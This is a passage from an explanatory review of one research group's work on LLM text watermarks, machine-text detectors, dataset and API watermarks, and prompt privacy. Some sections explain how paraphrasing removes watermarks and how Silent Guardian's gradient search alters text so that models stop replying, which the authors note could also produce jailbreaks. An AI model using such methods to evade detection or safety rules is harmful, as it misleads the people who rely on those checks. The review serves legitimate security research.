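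They concluded that attackers would struggle to remove the watermark without harming the meaning, but the evidence is fairly weak. For translation and polishing, it consists mostly of METEOR scores, which compare the wording of two texts and can be low even for a perfect paraphrase. The synonym attack succeeded using the watermark's own synonym program, which they had designed to preserve meaning.

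Results for a newer watermark also suggest that an attacker can remove the mark while keeping the meaning. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrased the marked texts, the test caught only 34.9% of those from one language model and 57.0% of those from another. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues' method also depends on particular words surviving, though this experiment did not test it.

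*CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a multi-bit watermark for model owners, states that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most watermarks that depend on individual tokens. It also describes a problem with predictable text. If only one word fits, replacing it may damage the writing, but keeping it adds no evidence of a watermark, so the detector may need a longer text. Synonym replacement has the same problem with legal clauses or technical terms, which may have no acceptable synonym.

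Testing has become tougher since 2023. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens and paraphrases them up to eight times in a row. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes an alternative to replacing single words, in which an open model rephrases the whole finished text and adds the watermark as it writes. A company with black-box access to the original model fully controls the rephrasing model, so it can use watermarks designed for model owners.

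### Why replacing words is not lossless

This editing cannot be performance-lossless in the sense that the group uses for images, because the model has already made its random choices by the time a third party sees the text. To swap words without changing the overall odds, the program would need the probability that the model would pick each synonym in that position, which black-box access does not provide. The program instead takes the closest synonym that carries a 1, which makes some words more common and others rarer than in the model's own output.

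A tester with enough samples can measure the difference. Yang and colleagues did this by using GPT-2 to estimate how predictable each text was. Marked answers were less predictable than ChatGPT's original answers but more predictable than human writing. They present this as greater variety in vocabulary, which may be harmless to readers, but it is also the kind of statistical trace that the lossless standard forbids.

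If the model's answers vary enough, a company could embed a user number without leaving a trace by using the scheme of Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in which it requests complete answers until one carries the right bits. But fitting a 32-bit number into one answer would take about four billion requests.

### Guessing the prompt and writing the text again

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on how models write. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, checks how probable the words are under a language model. To detect text from a closed model such as GPT-4, it has to use another model as a stand-in, which makes it less accurate. Trained classifiers need only the text, but they often fail on topics outside their training data.

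Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *DPIC*, tried to cancel out the topic. The group first posted the method as "GPT Paternity Test" and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, with Chen as corresponding author. It works in three steps:

1. An auxiliary model reads the text and guesses the prompt behind it. The instruction, which *IPAD* (2025) reproduces, tells the model to ask a question that the text would answer.
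2. The same model answers that question, which produces a second text on the same topic.
3. An encoder turns each text into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier uses both sets to decide whether a machine wrote the original.

A machine-written text should resemble its regenerated version more than a human text resembles its own. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on human and machine answers to the same questions, then tested it on news articles, stories and biomedical answers, which were not among the training topics. The table shows average AUROC, the probability that a random machine text gets a higher "machine" score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Models from 2023 and early 2024 generated the machine texts.

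| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 0.898 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| DPIC, using Vicuna-7b | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| DPIC, using ChatGPT | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.988 |

Yu and colleagues highlight DPIC's leads over Fast-DetectGPT of 6.76% on text from GPT-4 and 2.91% on text from Claude 3. On ChatGPT's text the lead was only 0.2 points, and the version of DPIC that used Vicuna, a small open model, fell slightly behind.

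Much of DPIC's advantage comes from its trained classifier. An older detector, DNA-GPT, cuts a text in half, has a model write a new ending and compares the two endings. With Vicuna, it scored 0.644 on ChatGPT's text. When Yu and colleagues kept DNA-GPT's rewriting step but added a trained classifier like DPIC's, the score rose to 0.884. DPIC's method of guessing the prompt and regenerating the whole text accounts for the rest of the rise, to 0.956.

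Similarity also may not explain all of DPIC's success. On ChatGPT's stories, a classifier given only the differences between the two sets of numbers scored 0.898, while one given both full sets scored 0.982. Yu and colleagues say that the full sets preserve more information. The full sets also let the classifier learn what machine writing looks like in general, without comparing the two.

Paraphrasing barely affected DPIC on news articles. When the paraphrasing model DIPPER reworded GPT-4's text, DPIC's AUROC went from 0.9996 to 0.9991, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.906 to 0.806. But news was DPIC's easiest domain, and its AUROC on ChatGPT's biomedical answers was only 0.908 even without paraphrasing. A teacher also can't tell from a high AUROC how many honest students the detector would accuse, because that depends on the threshold the teacher sets.

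The group applied the same idea to pictures in SemGIR, which it presented at ACM Multimedia in 2024. The method describes a picture in words, has an image model generate a new one from the description, and compares the two.

### Reading the middle layers

Text Fluoroscopy, which the group presented at the EMNLP conference in 2024, runs a text through an open language model and examines that model's internal states. It doesn't need to regenerate any text or have access to the model that may have written it. A language model processes text in layers, and the method turns each layer's internal state into word predictions to find the layer whose predictions differ most from those of the first and last layers. A trained classifier then uses that layer's features to judge whether the text is AI-written. The group reasons that the last layer mostly reflects what a text is about, while the middle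 layers hold more evidence of how it was written.

In *DetectZoo*, an outside team (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) put 36 text detectors into one toolkit and reran the Text Fluoroscopy experiments on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Chen's group had not released the trained classifier, so the team used the size of the difference between layers as a substitute score. The substitute got average AUROCs of 0.713, 0.625 and 0.842, well below Fast-DetectGPT's, but these results do not test the original claim.

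In DetectZoo, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.783 on ChatGPT's biomedical answers, compared with the 0.902 that Chen's group had reported, so the group does not appear to have understated its main competitor's performance. DetectZoo does not include the group's own detector, DPIC, so it provides no check on DPIC's scores.

### Detectors on newer and mixed text

In the DetectZoo results, detection scores also depend heavily on what the machine was asked to do. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.991 on news text that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, 0.731 on human articles that ChatGPT had polished, and 0.268, far worse than guessing, on articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. Two trained detectors, ImBD and ReMoDetect, still scored 0.866 and 0.933 on the rewritten articles. DPIC's main tests used text that models had generated, so its scores may not carry over to a student's essay that a chatbot has tidied up.

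*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) detects machine text by restoring the missing prompt, an idea close to DPIC's. In one of its comparisons, Fast-DetectGPT, the method that came closest to DPIC in 2023 and 2024, averaged only 0.71 on three harder benchmarks. Beating Fast-DetectGPT is therefore no longer a demanding test.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that recent general-purpose models can tell from a text alone whether a human or an AI wrote it. Texts of mixed authorship are harder to classify. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) turns human writing into AI writing in stages. At one intermediate stage, GPT-5.4 was right 60% of the time on essays and only 48 to 51% of the time on reports, news and abstracts.

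## How does the group protect data and models, and how far has it turned to large models?

Besides its work on watermarks and detectors, which deal with a model's output, Chen's group has tried to protect the model itself and what goes into it (training data, published writing and users' prompts). The group posted its main papers on this between October and December 2023, and each assumes a different adversary.

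### Tracing training data

*FunctionMarker* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is designed to show whether someone has trained a language model on a published question-and-answer dataset without permission. The dataset's owner adds invented facts to it and later asks the model about them, which works even if the owner can't look inside the model.

The facts are made-up mathematical functions whose coefficients carry the watermark. To embed the letters "AI", the owner takes their standard character codes, 65 and 73, and invents a function called sin_fun:

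y = sin 65x + 73

The owner then adds questions and answers about sin_fun to the dataset. A model trained on them can output the definition of sin_fun, and the coefficients in that definition encode the watermark. Each coefficient holds one character, or 8 bits.

Li and colleagues planted 15 functions in three public datasets and fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on those datasets. When asked ten questions about each function, the models gave the right formula 82 to 99% of the time. Describing a function as well as defining it improved accuracy, from 67% with the formula alone to 94% in one comparison.

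The paper's headline figure of 0.3% for the share of texts that must be marked appears to apply to each function separately. The test with 15 functions used 675 marked texts in a dataset of 15,000, or 4.5%. A single function needed only 45 marked texts, and the model answered all ten questions about it correctly.

A thief who knows about the method could try to remove the marked texts. Li and colleagues show examples in which GPT-3.5 reworded the texts and left the formulas intact, but they do not report testing a model trained on that text. When they added four or nine other functions, as a thief might, the model still answered at least nine of the ten questions about the original. Searching for odd function definitions and deleting them seems a more promising attack. Li and colleagues suggest making these definitions harder to find by mixing in ordinary mathematics and varying the functions,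 but they did not test this. Some of their functions, such as y = 6x + 1, had such small coefficients that a model that was never trained on the marked texts might guess them. Larger coefficients are better evidence but harder for a model to learn.

In a later version of the paper, the group used the same idea to protect models. The owner fine-tunes its model on invented Python functions before releasing it, which makes copies recognisable. The watermark held up to 30 characters, and two models returned it almost every time. This version needed more marked text, about 2% of the training data, to succeed more than 90% of the time. The method does not stop someone from training a new model on the marked model's ordinary answers, which never include the functions.

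DP2, an older method that Chen's page dates to 2022, protects image datasets through data poisoning. It alters the data to interfere with what a model learns from it.

### Proving which model is behind a service

Many companies build chatbots on a model accessed through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. A dishonest company may present someone else's model as its own, or sell a cheap model under a famous name. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Na Zhao, presents a way for the model's owner to detect such deception.

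Earlier watermarking methods of this kind trained a backdoor into the model, so that a secret input produced an identifying answer. The extra training could make the model less accurate at its intended task. Zhao and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a check to the API. The check uses a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key.

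1. The owner writes an ordinary prompt, computes its tag and attaches the tag to the end.
2. The API tests whether the end of each incoming prompt is a valid tag for the rest.
3. If it is, the API returns a statement of ownership. If not, it returns the model's normal answer.

The owner sends such a prompt to a suspicious chatbot. The chatbot returns the statement if it runs on the owner's API, but responds normally if it only claims to.

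The proof is a reduction, like the one for Gaussian Shading. A user could notice the check only by sending a prompt with a valid tag, and anyone who could do that without the key could forge the authentication code. The group again calls the result performance-lossless, a standard that is much easier to meet here because ordinary answers come directly from an unmodified model.

Zhao and colleagues measured only running time. The check takes about 0.014 milliseconds, 1.2 times as long as computing a plain hash, while a common type of digital signature took 65 times as long as the hash. The comparison with signatures is relevant because the design builds on work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who used signatures to construct undetectable backdoors.

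In the simplest version, the tag becomes a string of random words, which a reseller could easily filter out. Zhao and colleagues therefore also describe a version that hides the tag in fluent text. A language model continues the prompt, and each bit of the tag decides which half of the vocabulary the next token comes from. The ownership statement is also hidden, as a watermark in a normal-looking answer. A 512-bit tag takes about 512 tokens, so this version suits only services that accept long prompts.

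A reseller could still screen out machine-written prompts, though Zhao and colleagues argue that false alarms would drive away real customers. A company that sells a cheap model under a famous name could also forward suspicious prompts to the real model and pass on the correct reply.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help against someone who trains a copy on the model's answers. It also cannot identify a model whose weights someone has stolen, because the check is part of the API and the thief would not run it. The Python-function watermark would be more useful in that case because it is in the weights.

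### Text that makes a model stop

Writers may want to keep their work out of language models because people can use a model to plagiarise an article, turn it into a false rumour or work out private facts about its author. *Silent Guardian* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), led by Jiawei Zhao, describes a way to alter a text so that a model ends its reply before writing a word.

A language model finishes a reply by producing a special end token. Silent Guardian searches for small changes to the text that make this token likely to come first, which means minimising

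loss = −log p(end token | text)

The search uses a copy of the target model and repeats three steps, usually 15 times:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates how each possible replacement would affect it.
2. For each token in the text, it finds the ten tokens that the model represents most similarly and keeps the five with the most promising gradients.
3. It makes 1,024 versions of the text, each with one random replacement from these lists, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

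Many replacements only change a capital letter or swap a character for a lookalike, but others are obvious. In one example, "Can you help me" became "ShouldYou help me", and "gratitude" became "grat attitude". The replacements changed 21 to 46% of the characters in short prompts for one model, Vicuna, and about 6% in 120-token passages from a novel.

On the short prompts, the end token's probability averaged between 0.63 and 1.00 for Vicuna, depending on the topic, but only 0.22 to 0.70 for LLaMA and Guanaco. In practice, people usually add an instruction such as "Summarize the preceding text". The table shows how this changed the probability for the 120-token passages, with ranges covering three different instructions in each position.

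| Model | Text alone | Instruction before the text | Instruction after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.82 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.37–0.56 |
| LLaMA | 0.69 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.12–0.25 |
| Guanaco | 0.68 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.22–0.52 |

The writer can prepare for instructions by including some in the search. When Zhao and colleagues included five requests to rewrite the text, the probability on Vicuna averaged 0.81 across 100 other rewriting requests. But this works only if the writer can guess roughly what people will ask for.

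The protection is also fragile. Deleting 5% of the words at random lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.48, and deleting 20% lowered it to 0.15. Passages prepared for Vicuna scored only 0.16 on LLaMA, even though Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues did not test the closed GPT models, and they describe protection across models with different tokenizers as an open problem.

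A user may be able to get round it simply by trying again. If the end token has a probability of 0.8 at the start of a reply, a user who tries five times has about a two in three chance of getting a reply. Someone who runs an open model can also block the end token at that position.

Preparing one text took about 12 minutes on a single graphics card with the main settings, and about 6 seconds with the fastest. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same search could produce harder-to-detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules).

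### Hiding a prompt from the provider

Anyone who asks a commercial chatbot to work on a confidential document has to send it to the company that runs the model. In *InferDPT*, which first called its method PrivInfer, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that the company answers properly but wants to know what the document contains. The user's computer therefore replaces the words in the document before sending it. A small model on the same computer then uses the original document and the company's answer to write a version of the answer that fits the original.

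In one example, strong protection changed the user's text from "Sam lives in downtown Boston" to "Lin living at city Barcelona". Weak protection changed it to "Ben lives at urban Boston", which reveals the city. GPT-4 continued the altered sentence, and the small model can reuse any parts of the continuation that fit Sam.

The program chooses replacements with a method called RANTEXT. It represents each token as a point in a space where similar words are close together. It then adds random noise to the point for the original token, and the distance the point moves, r, sets a radius. Every token within that radius is a candidate, and the program picks one with a probability proportional to

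exp[(ε / 2) × (1 − d / r)]

where d is the candidate's distance from the original. The user sets ε, and a lower value gives more privacy. At ε = 2, the closest candidate is at most 2.7 times as likely as the furthest one. At ε = 10, it can be 148 times as likely.

This satisfies a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. For any two possible original words, the chances of getting a particular replacement differ by a factor of at most e^ε. But Tong and colleagues prove this only for words on the same candidate list, which is centred on the real word. The limit also applies to each word separately, so it protects a fact less when many words reveal it together.

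Attack tests are therefore important evidence. At ε = 6, an attacker who guessed the ten nearest tokens for each replacement found the original less than 10% of the time on average. An attacker who used BERT to guess from context recovered less than 20% of the tokens at every setting. Attacks using GPT-4 were more successful than those using BERT, but they recovered less from RANTEXT than from two older replacement methods.

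To test quality, Tong and colleagues protected the first 50 tokens of an article and asked for a 100-token continuation. The table shows MAUVE scores, which measure how closely a set of texts resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of text | GPT-4 without protection | Small model alone | InferDPT with RANTEXT, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.587 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.274 |
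| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.395 |

Tong and colleagues' description of the quality as comparable to GPT-4's is reasonable for news, but on scientific papers the method barely improved on the small model alone. RANTEXT probably loses too much from those papers, because it drops any word outside a list of 11,000 tokens, including many proper nouns. On two other measures, variety of wording and closeness to the topic, the method came near GPT-4 or beat it for all three types of text.

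The user needs enough computing power to run the small model, which takes up 3.9 gigabytes, and waits less than four extra seconds for 100 tokens. Continuing an article is a fairly easy task, since a passage about the wrong city can still supply useful phrases. A precise question about one person would be harder, because the company's model would be answering about someone else.

### How much the agenda has changed

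Most of Chen's published work is still about hidden messages. On 20 July 2024, dblp listed 57 books, journal articles and conference papers under his name. The table sorts them by subject, based on their titles, and leaves out preprints. The "Hidden messages" category includes methods for detecting such messages and related ways of hiding data in media.

| Years | Hidden messages | Content watermarks | Protection of data, models and privacy | Attacks on models and defences against them | Program analysis |
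|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019–2020 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2021–2022 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024, to July | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The group worked on protecting models before it turned to large ones. In 2022, for example, it published a watermark for speech-recognition models. It also studies attacks on models, including ways to reconstruct training data and to copy a model by querying it. The one paper on program analysis, *HexT5*, is about recovering information from compiled code.

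The turn to large models appeared first in preprints. The group posted its count-based text watermark and the detector later called DPIC in May 2023, PrivInfer in October, FunctionMarker in November, and the API watermark and Silent Guardian in December. Before May 2023, the group had mostly used language models as tools, such as GPT-2 to carry hidden messages and BERT to find synonyms.

A seventh preprint, *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, also appeared in December 2023. Chen is the eighth of its 13 authors, so it is weak evidence about his priorities.

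The two publication lists differ in how much of Chen's 2024 work is about hidden messages. On dblp, it is seven of 11 entries, counting preprints. On Chen's own page, it is three of ten papers. Of the other seven, six are about marking, detecting or protecting content in response to generative AI, and one is about an attack on models. Much of the difference comes from publishing delays, since Chen dates four of dblp's seven papers to 2023. The dblp list also stops before the autumn conferences, where the group presented DPIC and Text Fluoroscopy.

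Chen's page is therefore the better guide to what the group was doing by then, and it shows a shift towards generative AI. But only three of the ten papers are mainly about language models: DPIC, Text Fluoroscopy and Silent Guardian. Neither list has a title about defending models against jailbreaks or securing AI agents, though Chen's page also mentions three unnamed papers accepted for the AAAI conference in 2025.

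The group also kept working on steganography, partly to remove Discop's need for a shared key and access to the model's probabilities. One 2024 paper presents a public-key scheme, in which the sender needs only a key that the receiver can publish. Another covers hiding messages in images made by black-box generators.

Both lists end in 2024. In 2025, Chen co-wrote SparSamp, on hidden messages, and two papers on image watermarks, Gaussian Shading++ and T2SMark. These papers continue his earlier work, but they are too few to show how much of his research now concerns the security of large models.
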